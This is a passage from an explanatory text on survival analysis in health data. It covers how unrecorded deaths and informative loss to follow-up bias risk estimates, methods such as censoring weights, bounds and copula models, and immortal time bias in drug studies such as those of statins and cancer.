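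In hospital records, a patient who dies at home usually looks like one who has stopped coming. Sometimes new entries appear after the death because staff who have not heard about it keep sending letters and booking appointments.

In the earlier example, patients die at a rate of 0.15 a year and move away at a rate of 0.10, and the true five-year risk of the disease is 15.8%. An analyst who cannot tell the deaths from the moves can censor everyone who leaves the records, which gives an estimate of 22.1%, or count them all as disease-free, which gives 12.9%.

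The true risk lies between these limits if people who moved have the same disease risk as similar people who stayed. The analyst can narrow the range by assuming that a certain share of the departures were deaths. In this example the real share is 60%, which gives the correct risk of 15.8%. Assuming 40% gives 17.6%, and assuming 80% gives 14.3%.

### Hiding the deaths in a database that has them

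Barberio (2023), in *Evolving Healthcare Database Methods to Advance Pharmacoepidemiology*, measured the error in real patient data. She analysed the same people twice in Optum, a large US claims database that includes death records from the Social Security Administration. The first analysis counted deaths as competing events. The second treated each death as an ordinary end of enrolment, which is how it would appear in a database without death records.

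The patients were 34,527 people aged 55 or over with diabetes or vascular disease who had started the blood pressure drug telmisartan (7,282) or ramipril (27,245). The outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or a hospital admission for heart failure. Barberio used weights to balance the two groups on about 70 characteristics, and further weights to account for people who left the plan.

Other researchers had already used these drugs to imitate a clinical trial in MarketScan, a claims database with incomplete death records. They excluded people with a short life expectancy, as the trial had. Barberio kept those people to have enough deaths to study.

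The table shows her results for ramipril. In each pair, the first risk is calculated by counting deaths as competing events and the second by censoring them. The death rates are for both drugs together.

| Age | Deaths per 1,000 person-years | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55–64 | 8.7 | 4.5% / 4.5% | 10.7% / 10.8% | 16.2% / 16.4% |
| 65–74 | 22.2 | 6.8% / 6.8% | 16.3% / 16.7% | 23.8% / 24.7% |
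| 75 or over | 68.9 | 13.0% / 13.3% | 29.1% / 30.6% | 39.7% / 43.2% |
| All | 28.4 | 7.2% / 7.3% | 16.9% / 17.4% | 24.2% / 25.5% |

The largest gap, at five years in the oldest group, was 3.6 percentage points before rounding, or about 8% of the censored estimate. Barberio puts this group's five-year risk of death at 14.4%, so the rule of thumb from the section on heart risk scores (half the risk of dying of something else) gives 7%. Among people under 65, the gap was only 0.2 points even after five years.

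The comparison between the drugs changed less. Telmisartan users had 0.7 fewer events per 100 people over five years than ramipril users with deaths counted, and 1.1 fewer with deaths censored. In the oldest group, the differences were 3.0 with deaths counted and 3.9 with deaths censored. All four confidence intervals included zero, so either analysis would have led a reader to the same conclusion.

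Barberio suspects that the errors largely cancelled out because people on the two drugs died at similar rates. In other comparisons, death rates may differ more. In the constant-rate example, a drug that doubled the death hazard would lower the five-year risk of disease from 15.8% to 11.8%, but an analyst who censored deaths would see no difference between the drugs.

### Raising the death rate in simulated patients

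Older people also have more heart attacks and change insurers less often, so comparing age groups cannot isolate the effect of mortality. Barberio therefore simulated patients and doubled or tripled their death rate while leaving the other rates alone. Among simulated ramipril users aged 75 or over, the censored five-year estimate stayed at about 43.5%, while the estimate that counted deaths fell from 37.3% to 28.6%. The gap between the two grew from 6.2 points to 11.1 when the death rate doubled and to 14.9 when it tripled.

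These gaps are too large to apply directly to the real patients. Even before Barberio raised the death rate, 34% of the oldest simulated patients died within five years, compared with 14.4% in the real data.

A second simulation kept the real patients' characteristics and all the correlations among them. In the oldest group, the gap grew from 3.2 points to 5.0 and 6.0 at higher death rates. The censored estimate also fell, from 32.6% to 29.0%, although a higher death rate should not change it if deaths are independent of heart disease. It probably fell because the patients who died were also more prone to heart attacks and strokes, and the weights did not fully correct for this.

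Barberio also simulated what happens when the people most likely to die are unusually likely, or unlikely, to leave their insurer. Half the patients had a characteristic that multiplied their death rate by five. In one version it also made them five times as likely to leave, and in the other a fifth as likely. Death rates and heart disease rates were the same in both versions, so the true risk was too. Yet the analysis that counted deaths gave a five-year risk of 22.4% in the first and 20.9% in the second.

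The first estimate is higher because many of the people most likely to die left early, so those who remained died at a lower rate than the full group would have. The weights could not correct for this because they did not include the characteristic. A database can therefore record every death among its current members and still give the wrong risk if frail people tend to leave.

Barberio concludes that a database without complete death records is good enough if mortality stays low throughout follow-up. She recommends a database with complete death records if patients are old or follow-up is long. The gaps she reports are probably too small, because Optum's death records became less complete in 2011. Some of the deaths she meant to count were missing, and her first analysis censored those patients too.

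### Predicting which departures were deaths

When a database has no death records, the claims from a person's last year may still show that death was near. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a regression model to estimate the probability that someone who left a health plan had died. Its inputs were the person's age, sex, region, chronic illnesses, the month they left and the care they used in the previous year. The strongest predictors were age, metastatic cancer and the type of care, such as a hospital stay or hospice.

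The analyst chooses the probability above which a departure counts as a death. With a threshold of 30%, the model identified 68.4% of the deaths and correctly classified 98.5% of the people who were still alive. If 1,000 people leave and 50 of them have died, the model identifies 34 of the deaths and also labels 14 living people as dead. Its total of 48 deaths is close to the true 50, but three in ten of those 48 people are alive.

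This near-balance depends on the share of departures that are deaths. If 27.6% of the people who left had died, as in the Medicare supplement, a model with the same accuracy would label 200 in every 1,000 as dead when 276 were. In a young workforce where only 1% had died, it would label 22 in every 1,000 as dead when 10 were.

In the constant-rate example with people who move away, using the model would lower the estimated five-year risk from 22.1% to 17.4%, removing about three-quarters of the error. This calculation optimistically assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the disease under study. The model relies on signs of serious illness, so it will tend to miss sudden deaths among people with few claims and to label very ill people as dead when they have only changed insurers.

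In *Distinguishing Death from Disenrollment*, Young, Dasgupta and colleagues used the algorithm when estimating the risk of returning to hospital. Very ill people are among the most likely to return, so counting some of them as dead while they are still alive would make the estimate too low. Missed deaths raise the estimate, and the analyst cannot tell from the claims which error is larger.

The accuracy figures are uncertain because Dasgupta and colleagues checked the model against Social Security records, hospital discharges and death indicators in the claims, all of which miss some deaths. Some of the 14 people who seem to be alive may have died.

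### Patients whom hospitals list as alive

Neil Wenger and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for unrecorded deaths among 11,698 seriously ill patients at the university's 41 primary care clinics. All had visited at least twice in the previous year, so staff knew them better than most patients. UCLA Health reports that the clinics had recorded 2,920 deaths and that the researchers found another 676 in California's public death file.

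Of the 3,596 patients who died, the clinics listed 676 (19%) as alive. These 676 were 8% of the 8,778 patients listed as alive, a share that UCLA Health's summary incorrectly gives as about 20%.

Among the 676 patients, 541 had some contact with the clinics or an open appointment after they died. The clinics sent 221 of them a total of 920 letters about preventive care such as flu shots and cancer screening.

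*Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased* (Vidorreta, Dudley and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper, describes the team's method. California's public file contains no Social Security numbers, so the researchers matched patients by name, sex and date of birth. They found 677 matches. One of these patients had 317 contacts after the supposed death and turned out to be alive. The researchers then checked the charts of 71 of the other 676 and found no one else alive.

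The charts of 23 of those 71 patients already mentioned the death, for example in a doctor's note or a discharge summary from another hospital. About half the phone calls to the 71 patients' homes after they died were about the death, including condolence calls. Nobody had updated the field that shows whether a patient is alive. A language model that read the notes could find some of these deaths, but the charts of the other two-thirds of the patients did not mention the death.

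The true number of missing deaths is probably higher than 676. The strict matching rule would miss people whose names were misspelled or had changed after marriage. The clinics were also taking part in a trial that sent patients letters and surveys, and staff recorded some deaths only because this mail came back.

Patients whose deaths the clinics missed were older on average than those whose deaths they recorded (79.9 years against 78.1), and they tended to live in more deprived areas. A comparison of death rates in rich and poor areas based on the clinics' records would therefore understate the gap.

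Entries made after death create a further problem for analysts who end follow-up at the last entry in the record. A letter sent a year after a patient died adds a year in which the patient seems to be alive and free of disease. This can improve an estimate of disease risk. If all the dead stay in the group at risk until the end of the study, as they do in the Fine–Gray model, the estimate equals the cumulative incidence. But the estimated death rate will be too low, as will the estimated disease rate among the living.

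### The dead in data for medical AI

*Invisible and Immortal* (2026) examines how deaths appear in records that developers use to train medical AI. One of its two datasets comes from MIMIC-IV, a widely used database of records from a Boston hospital. The other contains artificial patients from the program Synthea, which generates their deaths along with their illnesses.

None of the 4,506 diagnosis entries from MIMIC-IV recorded a death, although 31% of the patients had died. The hospital's own data on visits and admissions missed 51.6% of the deaths, which were identified only through a link to outside death records.

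The sample seems to have been very small. Patients averaged 15 to 19 diagnoses per admission, so 4,506 entries correspond to 240 to 300 admissions, while the full database has hundreds of thousands. The figures would all fit the free demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, which has 100 patients. In that case there were 31 deaths, and 51.6% is 16 of them. With so few deaths, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 68%.

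Diagnosis codes describe the conditions that staff treat, so the lack of deaths among them is no surprise. Hospitals record a death as a discharge status and enter its date in a separate field. *Invisible and Immortal* also reports that none of 104,291 clinical entries in exported files carried a death flag. The export format stores that flag with the patient's demographic details, where one per patient is enough.

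The paper's conclusion that an AI trained on coded data "learns the dead as if living" is true only if developers leave out the death field. The developers of Delphi-2M included it. The warning is still useful because a developer who exports only the tables of diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results will lose every death without seeing an error message.

### Where US death records come from

Researchers can add deaths to claims or hospital records by linking them to another source. *Validation of an all-source composite mortality endpoint in the US population* describes the main ones:

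| Source | Deaths it covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| National Death Index | Death certificates from all states and territories | Final file appears at least 12 months after the year ends; no commercial use |
| Social Security death file | Deaths reported to the Social Security Administration | Fewer state records since 2011; three-year delay in public versions |
| Obituaries | Notices from newspapers and funeral homes, burial records | Scattered among many suppliers |
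| Discharge status in claims | Deaths during a hospital stay | Misses deaths elsewhere |

Researchers usually judge other sources of death data against the National Death Index. The Social Security file used to be a convenient substitute, but in November 2011 the agency stopped releasing death records received from the states. According to Barberio, this removed 4.2 million past deaths from the file and kept out about a million new ones each year. A study that uses the file for years before and after the change could show a fall in mortality that never happened.

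State death files can also be hard to use. California makes its full death data available to financial institutions for fraud prevention, but Wenger told UCLA Health that the law prevents the state from giving the data to hospitals.

When deaths are recorded late, some will be missing from the end of a study. Suppose a researcher has claims up to December 2025 but a death file that is complete only up to December 2022. Anyone whose later death is missing from the file will look like someone who survived or left the data for another reason. The simplest remedy is to end everyone's follow-up in December 2022, even though this discards three years of claims.

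### How many deaths the combined sources find

Several companies and research groups now combine these sources and check the result against the National Death Index. The best recent result comes from ConcertAI, which sells data on cancer patients. Its combination of health records, obituaries, government data and claims found 95.0% of the 14,241 deaths among 32,358 patients. Adding the claims raised this figure by 5.2 percentage points. When a death appeared in both the combined data and the index, the dates agreed within five days in 97.9% of cases.

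Other combinations of data sources found a smaller share of deaths. *Evaluation of Mortality Data Sources Compared to the National Death Index* reports 88.9% among 40,692 people with advanced cancer. *Validation of a composite mortality end point*, a study by the company Tempus, reports 82% among 17,597 cancer patients. Of the patients listed as alive in Tempus's data, 23% had died.

The constant-rate example can also show how these percentages affect a risk estimate when the analyst counts the deaths in the data and censors the patients whose deaths are missing.

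| Share of deaths in the data | Estimated five-year risk of disease |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| 35% (roughly the share that occur in hospital) | 19.6% |
| 82% | 16.7% |
| 88.9% | 16.4% |
| 95% | 16.1% |
| All | 15.8% |

Even the least complete of the three combinations removes most of the error. The table assumes deaths are missing at random, but ConcertAI's results suggest they are not. Its data contained 96.7% of deaths in the Midwest but 90.1% in the West. The figure was 95.5% for white patients, 94.0% for Black patients and 91.6% for patients of other races. All three validations covered only people with cancer, who see doctors often, and deaths may be harder to find among people who rarely do.

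Combined sources can also list living people as dead. This apparent error was most common in ConcertAI's data for pancreatic cancer that had spread. Of about 104 such patients with no death in the National Death Index, ConcertAI listed roughly 42 as dead. The index had probably missed some of these deaths, since most people with this cancer die quickly. If all 42 deaths were real, the index missed about 4% of the deaths in this group.

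### What regulators ask for

In its 2024 guidance on real-world data, the Food and Drug Administration tells drug companies to define enrolment or continuous care in the study protocol and to document how patients move in and out of health plans. Those definitions determine whether an analyst treats a gap in the claims as a short break, a change of insurer or a possible death.

The agency has also supported work on linking claims to the National Death Index. ASPE, the planning office of the US health department, has published a report on a pilot study in six health plans. The researchers compared people who took drugs for an irregular heartbeat between 2000 and 2017 with similar people who did not. They searched the index for patients whose deaths the plans had recorded and for "potential deaths", meaning patients who had left the plan and not come back. A third group consisted of patients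 whose plan's data ended before their follow-up was complete.

This approach limits the search to patients whose vital status is in doubt or whose recorded death needs confirmation. The analyst can then count the matched deaths as competing events and censor the other patients who left. The index does not record whether people who left alive later developed the disease, so the analyst still has to assume that they resemble the patients who stayed.

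## HIV clinics that traced the patients they had lost

Researchers can look up a missing patient in a death index only if the country keeps one. Zambia was still piloting a national registry when Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018) measured how many people die on HIV treatment, so for *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* they sent health workers to look for patients who had stopped coming to their clinics. Death was the outcome in this study, so loss to follow-up was ordinary censoring, but nobody knew how informative that censoring was.

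### The Zambian survey

The electronic records of 64 government clinics in four provinces listed 165,464 adults who had come in for HIV treatment between August 2013 and July 2015. Of these, 28,111 (17%) were more than 90 days late for an appointment, the survey's definition of lost. Holmes and colleagues chose 32 clinics at random, with larger clinics more likely to be picked, and drew a random sample of 2,892 lost patients. Health workers tried at least three times to find each person, searching paper files, making phone calls and travelling to patients' communities by bicycle, bus or motorcycle.

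The researchers learned whether 2,163 of the 2,892 patients (75%) were alive, and about 17% of those 2,163 were dead. They then weighted the traced patients to represent all the lost patients, with each standing for 13 people on average.

| Two-year risk of death | Before tracing | After tracing | 95% confidence interval after tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1.9% | 7.0% | 5.7%–8.4% |
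| Patients who started treatment during the study | 2.1% | 8.3% | 6.1%–10.7% |

These risks are measured from the start of treatment, when death rates are highest. Most patients had started years earlier, so the researchers used delayed entry. A simple count gives a lower figure of about 4%, found by adding 17% of the lost patients to the 1% of all patients whose deaths the clinics already knew about.

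The weak point is that the fate of a quarter of the sample stayed unknown. Holmes and colleagues found no difference in recorded characteristics between these patients and the ones they found, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. About 13% of the lost patients had died if all those who could not be found were alive, and about 38% if all of them were dead. Total deaths in the simple count would then be between 3% and 7% of all patients, and even the lower figure is three times what the clinics had recorded.

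Tracing also changed which province had the highest death rate among new patients. It was Southern Province in the recorded data and Western Province after correction, at 8.7 deaths per 100 person-years. The corrected rate was three times the recorded one in Eastern Province and nine times in Lusaka Province. The middle half of clinics had rates from 3.5 to 7.5, and the worst clinic had 13.4. Some of this spread must be chance, because the health workers found out what had happened to only about 23 new patients per clinic.

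Many patients were lost because they had died. Half of the new patients who died had never missed a visit. The clinics had recorded only about a quarter of all deaths, so for many of these patients the first missed appointment came after death.

### A thousand patients by hand

Suppose a clinic starts 1,000 patients on treatment and loses track of 300 within two years. Of the other 700, 20 die in that time. An analyst who drops the lost patients gets a two-year risk of death of 20/700, or 2.9%.

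The clinic then traces a random sample of 60 lost patients and finds that 15 have died. Each of the 60 represents five lost patients, so the estimated number of deaths among the 300 is 75. The corrected risk is

$$\frac{20+5\times15}{1000}=9.5\%$$

Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 13%. Without tracing, the clinic would know only that the risk was between 2%, if no lost patient had died, and 32%, if all had.

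### Weighting the patients who stay

Most researchers cannot trace the patients they lose, so they try to correct for the loss using the records they have. One method is inverse probability of censoring weighting, which was introduced earlier with every patient equally likely to move away. In practice that chance varies between patients, and the analyst has to estimate it. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes the usual procedure.

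The analyst divides follow-up into visits and fits a logistic regression that predicts who leaves at each visit, among those still present. Its inputs are characteristics from the start of the study, such as age and sex, and measurements that change over time. For patient $i$ at visit $k$, the model gives a probability of leaving, $p_{ik}$. A patient who is still present at visit $v$ gets the weight

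$$W_{iv}=\prod_{k=1}^{v}\frac{1}{1-p_{ik}}$$

which is one divided by the probability of having stayed that long. Someone with a 10% chance of leaving at each of three visits has a weight of 1.37, and someone with a 30% chance has a weight of 2.92. The analyst then calculates the risk as usual but counts each remaining patient $W$ times. Lost patients count for nothing after they leave. If a few patients have very large weights, the estimate becomes unstable, so analysts often put a second, simpler estimate of the probability of staying in the numerator instead of 1.

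Suppose the clinic's records include each patient's count of the immune cells that HIV destroys.

| Immune cell count | Patients | Retained | Deaths among retained | Weight | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 200 | 12 | 2.0 | 24.0 |
| High | 600 | 500 | 8 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 20 | | 33.6 |

The weighted risk is 3.4%. Weighting raised the estimate because patients with low counts were more likely both to leave and to die, but it is still far below 9.5%.

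### When the cause of loss is not in the records

The weights work only if the recorded variables explain why patients leave. *Impact of the DREAMS interventions on Common mental disorders*, a study of young women in Kenya, bases its weights on characteristics such as age, pregnancy and sexual history at enrolment. It explicitly assumes that among women with similar characteristics, loss is unrelated to mental health. This assumption would fail if depression made some of these women harder to find.

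Suppose that 190 of the clinic's patients were too ill to travel easily, and that half of them died and nobody else did. Forty of the 190 managed to keep coming and 150 were lost, which gives the example's 20 deaths among the retained patients and 75 among the lost. If the clinic had recorded who was too ill to travel, each of the 40 would have had a weight of 190/40, or 4.75. Their 20 deaths would then have counted as 95, and the method would have given exactly 9.5%.

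Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025) use tumour grade to make the same point in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*. An aggressive tumour makes a patient more likely to relapse and more likely to drop out. If the data omit the grade, patients with identical records have different risks, and those who drop out are the sicker ones.

Adjusting for more variables does not help when patients are lost because they died, as often happened in Zambia. The lost group then contains the unrecorded deaths by definition, however carefully the analyst matches these patients to those who stayed.

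### Why the data cannot reveal dependence

Without further assumptions, researchers cannot tell from records whether loss to follow-up is related to risk, just as they cannot tell whether disease and death are independent. Tsiatis (1975) proved this for competing causes of death in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, and the same mathematics applies when one of the two events is a patient's loss to follow-up.

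The records show the rates of death and loss at each moment among patients still under observation. Consider a hypothetical population in which each person's time of death is drawn from the first rate and their time of loss is drawn independently from the second. This population would have the same numbers of deaths and losses at every moment as the real one. Tsiatis therefore warned that a good fit does not confirm that the two times are independent.

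He gave an example in which the probability that death would come after $t_1$ and loss after $t_2$ is

$$H(t_1,t_2)=\exp(-0.1\,t_1-0.2\,t_2-0.02\,t_1t_2)$$

Setting $t_2$ to zero gives the true survival curve, $\exp(-0.1t)$, and a five-year risk of death of 39.3%. In this example healthier people tend to leave, so the death rate among those still under observation is $0.1+0.02t$. An analyst who assumes independence gets $\exp(-0.1t-0.01t^2)$ and a five-year risk of 52.8%.

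### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

The range from 2% to 32% accurately summarizes the clinic's records, but it is too wide to be of much use. *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves* (Slud and Rubinstein, 1983) describes a way to narrow it. The analyst specifies $\rho$, the ratio of the death rate among patients who have left to the rate among those still under observation. A ratio of 1 gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, and ratios of zero and infinity give the widest bounds.

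Here is the method applied to the 1,000 patients, on the simplifying assumption that the 300 left at the start:

| Death rate of lost patients relative to retained ones | Two-year risk of death |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 3.7% |
| 6 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 9.5% |
| 23 | 16.6% |
| Infinite | 32.0% |

Slud and Rubinstein illustrated their bounds with 167 prostate cancer patients who had died of cardiovascular causes. They treated heart attack as the outcome and censored deaths from strokes and blood clots, so their curves describe survival if nobody died of strokes or blood clots. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival at 51 months was 31.0%. The widest bounds were 17.4% and 43.1%, and ratios between one half and two narrowed them to 25.7% and 35.8%.

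*Adjusting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up*, a study of five HIV programmes in sub-Saharan Africa, estimated that lost patients died at 6 to 23 times the rate of those in care. An analyst at the imaginary clinic who used the narrower range, with a ratio of up to two, would have reported a risk of at most 3.7%, which would be too low if the clinic's lost patients resembled those in the study. The five programmes had not traced every lost patient, so the researchers filled in the missing survival times with death rates from earlier tracing studies. This assumes that patients lost in one place resemble those lost in another, which the variation between Zambian clinics makes doubtful for any single clinic.

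In clinical trials, knowledge of the disease can limit the range. Wang, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis*, ask the analyst for the longest time that dropouts could be expected to survive on average. Average survival then lies between two limits:

$$E[\tilde T]\;\le\;E[T]\;\le\;E[\tilde T]+\gamma\,\xi$$

$\tilde T$ is the time a patient was observed, $T$ is the true survival time, $\xi$ is the share of patients who drop out, and $\gamma$ is the assumed limit on their remaining survival. Wang and colleagues suggest setting $\gamma$ to three months for some lung cancer trials, in which patients typically die within two to five months of dropping out. If 40% of patients drop out of each arm and the treated group is observed for two months longer on average, the true benefit lies between 0.8 and 3.2 months. With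 a limit of five months, the benefit lies between zero and four months, so the trial no longer shows that the drug works.

### Choosing between models when patients drop out

The same uncertainty affects comparisons of prediction models. The integrated Brier scores in the neural network benchmarks above rely on censoring weights, which can be wrong. In *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*, Komiyama and Matsuda (2026) calculated the range of possible scores without assuming anything about why people leave. For each person lost to follow-up, they found the event times that would give the model its best and worst scores.

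In one of their simulations, 30% of people dropped out for reasons related to the outcome. The usual 95% confidence interval contained the true score in 64% of samples of 250 people but only 12% of samples of 1,000, because larger samples made the interval narrower without moving it closer to the true score. The researchers also compared models on three real, non-medical datasets. The data alone supported the usual ranking of the models for mortgages, where 0.4% of records were censored, but not for music service users (22% censored) or unemployment (56% censored).

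These bounds include extreme cases that may be implausible, so they do not prove that the usual rankings are wrong. But they mean that a developer who ranks one model above another using hospital data with heavy dropout is relying partly on an assumption about the missing patients.

### Joint models of measurements and survival

Clinics often measure the same thing many times, and the trend may show that a patient is getting worse before he disappears. A joint model uses that information. One part describes each patient's trajectory and the other makes the risk of death depend on it:

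$$m_i(t)=(\beta_0+b_{0i})+(\beta_1+b_{1i})\,t\qquad\qquad h_i(t)=h_0(t)\exp\left(\gamma x_i+\alpha\,m_i(t)\right)$$

Here $m_i(t)$ is the patient's underlying level, and the measurements scatter around it. The $b$ terms are how far the patient's starting level and slope differ from the average. In the hazard, $x_i$ is the patient's characteristics at the start, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the current level affects the death rate.

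In *Dynamic mortality predictions from serum albumin in dialysis patients*, Damgov, Kieser and colleagues (2025) fitted such models to levels of the blood protein albumin. Their data came from a trial that included 314 patients on peritoneal dialysis, which filters blood through the lining of the abdomen, and 315 on haemodialysis, which uses a machine. Among the peritoneal dialysis patients, each fall in albumin of 1 gram per litre raised the death rate by 22% to 28%, depending on the model. For a typical 60-year-old, the researchers estimated a one-year risk of death of 9% at an albumin level of 38 grams per litre and 19% at 34.

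The models also predicted deaths better than Cox regression. For one-year predictions made 18 months after the start of peritoneal dialysis, their AUC was between 0.89 and 0.93, compared with 0.72 for a Cox model that used albumin from the start and 0.83 for one that used the latest value. That test included at most 78 patients, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Half of the models treated a transplant or a switch to haemodialysis as a competing event. None modelled dropout, which ended a patient's follow-up. The models therefore assume that dropouts die at the rate their albumin and other recorded characteristics predict. Albumin trends give this some support, since average albumin fell in the year before death but stayed level in censored patients. This comparison would not detect patients who left because of a problem that does not affect albumin.

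A joint model can include dropout as another event that depends on the same trajectory. The analyst then assumes that the trajectory explains the whole connection between dropping out and dying, and that it continues in the same way after the last measurement. In Zambia, the analyst would often have had no trajectory to use, because half of the new patients who were lost had been on treatment for 49 days or less, and a quarter for no more than a day.

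### Copula models

A copula is a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. If $S_T(t)$ is the probability of surviving beyond $t$ and $S_C(c)$ is the probability of staying under observation beyond $c$, then

$$P(T>t,\ C>c)=\mathcal{C}\left(S_T(t),\,S_C(c)\right)$$

Under independence, $\mathcal{C}$ multiplies the two probabilities. The Clayton copula, a common alternative, is $(u^{-\theta}+v^{-\theta}-1)^{-1/\theta}$, where a larger $\theta$ means a stronger link. If both probabilities are 50%, independence gives a 25% chance of being alive and still under observation, while a Clayton copula with $\theta=2$ gives 38%.

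Suppose that patients under observation die at a rate of 0.05 a year and disappear at a rate of 0.10. The estimated five-year risk of death depends on which copula the analyst assumes:

| Assumed link between death and loss | Five-year risk of death |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Clayton, $\theta=2$ | 32.0% |
| Clayton, $\theta=6$ | 43.5% |
| Every lost patient dies at once | 52.8% |

All four rows fit the same data equally well. *Copula-Based Deep Survival Models for Dependent Censoring*, by Foomani, Cooper and colleagues (2023), was the first to combine a copula with neural networks for this problem. The user chooses the copula family based on knowledge of the disease, and training estimates $\theta$.

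*Deep Copula-Based Survival Analysis for Dependent Censoring with Identifiability Guarantees* (Zhang, Ling and Zhang, 2023) presents a network that also learns the copula, from a broad class called Archimedean copulas that includes Clayton's. Its guarantee is consistent with Tsiatis's proof because it requires both distributions to belong to a standard family, such as the Weibull or log-normal, whereas his proof allowed them to have any shape.

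In the example, the underlying death rate is constant if there is no link, but with $\theta=2$ it has to rise from 0.05 to 0.10 over the five years to produce the same data. Restricting a model to constant rates would therefore produce an estimate of no link. That estimate would be right if death rates really are constant, but researchers cannot confirm this from the records because nobody observed the lost patients.

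Zhang and colleagues also offer a version in which neural networks learn the shapes of the distributions. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover it. On artificial data with a known link, its survival curves were closer to the truth than those of DeepHit and several other models. The results on the two real datasets are less convincing. In one, a study of breast cancer relapse, the "censored" patients include women who died. The model therefore estimates the risk of relapse in a world without death, and the calibration plots cannot show whether that estimate is right.

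Lillelund and colleagues used copulas to correct the Brier score. On 12 partly simulated datasets with known event times, this reduced the average error by 12% to 16%. But the corrected score was often worse at identifying the best models. In data based on MIMIC-IV, it found at least two of the true top three models in 13 of 40 runs, compared with 33 for the ordinary weighted score. They recommend repeating the evaluation with several plausible copulas. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) also uses an assumed copula for sensitivity analysis and reports bounds.

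## Statins, cancer and follow-up that starts at the wrong time

Holmes and colleagues knew when each Zambian patient had started treatment but had difficulty finding out how follow-up had ended. Studies that compare users of a drug with non-users can also go wrong at the start of follow-up. If an analyst identifies users by prescriptions they received after follow-up began, every user must have lived long enough to get one, so a useless drug will appear to prolong life.

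### A useless drug that seems to save lives

Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital after the same illness, and 100 die in each of the next two years. At the end of year one, half of the 900 survivors start a drug that does nothing, so 50 of the 100 patients who die in year two are taking it.

The analyst then splits the patients into "ever users" and "never users". Of the 450 ever users, 50 (11%) died. The never users are the other 450 survivors plus the 100 patients who died in year one, before anyone had started the drug. Of these 550 people, 150 (27%) died. If the analyst counts from the end of year one instead, 50 of the 450 people (11%) in each group die.

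Because of how the analyst defined the groups, no user could have died in the first year of follow-up. This period is called immortal time. A language model agent can write the one line of code that splits patients this way as easily as a researcher can.

*Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* (2026) distinguishes misclassified immortal time, which the analyst counts as time on the drug, from excluded immortal time, which the analyst leaves out. Both make the drug look better than it is. If deaths happen in the middle of each year on average, the example gives these death rates per 100 person-years:

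| How the analyst treats the users' first year | Users | Non-users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As time on the drug | 5.7 | 16.2 | 0.35 |
| Leaves it out | 11.8 | 16.2 | 0.73 |
| As time off the drug | 11.8 | 10.9 | 1.08 |
| Compares the groups in year two only | 11.8 | 11.8 | 1.00 |

The third row puts the time in the right group, but the ratio is still slightly off because the death rate rose in year two, when all the drug use took place. Comparing people at the same point in follow-up removes that difference.

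The bias grows with mortality. If a fifth of the patients died each year, the gap between ever users and never users would widen from 16 to 27 percentage points. In simulations of surgery for advanced colon cancer, *Immortal time bias in older vs younger age groups* (2023) also found a larger bias among older patients, who are more likely to die early.

Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, give the example of surgery for lung cancer in elderly people. Surgery rarely happens immediately after diagnosis, so the researchers who studied it had to allow six months for patients to have the operation. If an analyst compares patients who have surgery within those six months with everyone else, patients who die while waiting for an operation are counted in the group without surgery.

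Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025) report in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* that 70% of a sample of 200 observational drug studies published in 2022 had at least one design error of this kind. The figure in the 2026 article is over 75%.

### Patients who have already taken the drug for years

Another common error is to enrol prevalent users, people who were already taking the drug when follow-up began. Like the UK Biobank participants, they had to survive long enough to be enrolled. Suppose a drug causes heart attacks in 30 of every 1,000 women during the first year and has no effect afterwards. A study of women who have taken it for at least a year will miss all 30. These women may even have fewer heart attacks than non-users, because the most vulnerable users have already left the group.

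This happened with hormone therapy after the menopause. In 1996 Grodstein and colleagues found less heart disease among women who were taking hormones than among women who were not. A later randomised trial found more heart disease among women who started hormones than among those on placebo. According to Hansford and colleagues, Hernán and colleagues then reanalysed Grodstein's data, comparing women who started hormones with women who didn't, and found an increase similar to the trial's.

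### Do statins prevent cancer?

Early research on statins and cancer had both problems. A 2007 study of US veterans by Khurana and colleagues found an odds ratio for lung cancer of 0.23 for people who had taken statins for more than four years compared with non-users, as if the drug prevented about three-quarters of cases.

Requiring four years of use can make statins appear to greatly reduce cancer risk even if they have no effect on it. Suppose 1% of people get cancer each year whether or not they take statins, and a study follows them for six years, counting statin use up to diagnosis. Ignoring deaths, a person with more than four years of use can get cancer only in the last two years of the study, so long-term users have a risk of at most 2.0%, compared with 5.9% for people who never take a statin.

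*Statins and the Lifetime Outcomes of MASLD* (2026), a review of statins in fatty liver disease, points out that only patients who survive, tolerate the drug and stay in care can build up years of use. Requiring a longer minimum period of use also adds immortal time, so immortal time bias alone can make the benefit appear to grow with use. Researchers often treat that pattern as evidence that a drug works. *Problem of immortal time bias in cohort studies* (Lévesque et al., 2010) criticises a study that reported a 26% lower risk of diabetes progression after a year or more on statins.

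In *Avoidable flaws in observational analyses* (2019), Barbra Dickerman and colleagues tested how much such flaws mattered. They used the electronic health records of 733,804 UK adults, of whom 28,408 developed cancer over ten years of follow-up. They first compared people who started a statin with people who did not, assigning each person to a group using only information available when follow-up began. The hazard ratio for cancer was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.05).

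After ten years, cancer-free survival was 0.5 percentage points lower among people who started a statin (95% confidence interval from 1.0 points lower to no difference). When the researchers estimated the effect of keeping to the chosen strategy, cancer-free survival was 0.3 points lower with statins (from 1.5 lower to 0.5 higher).

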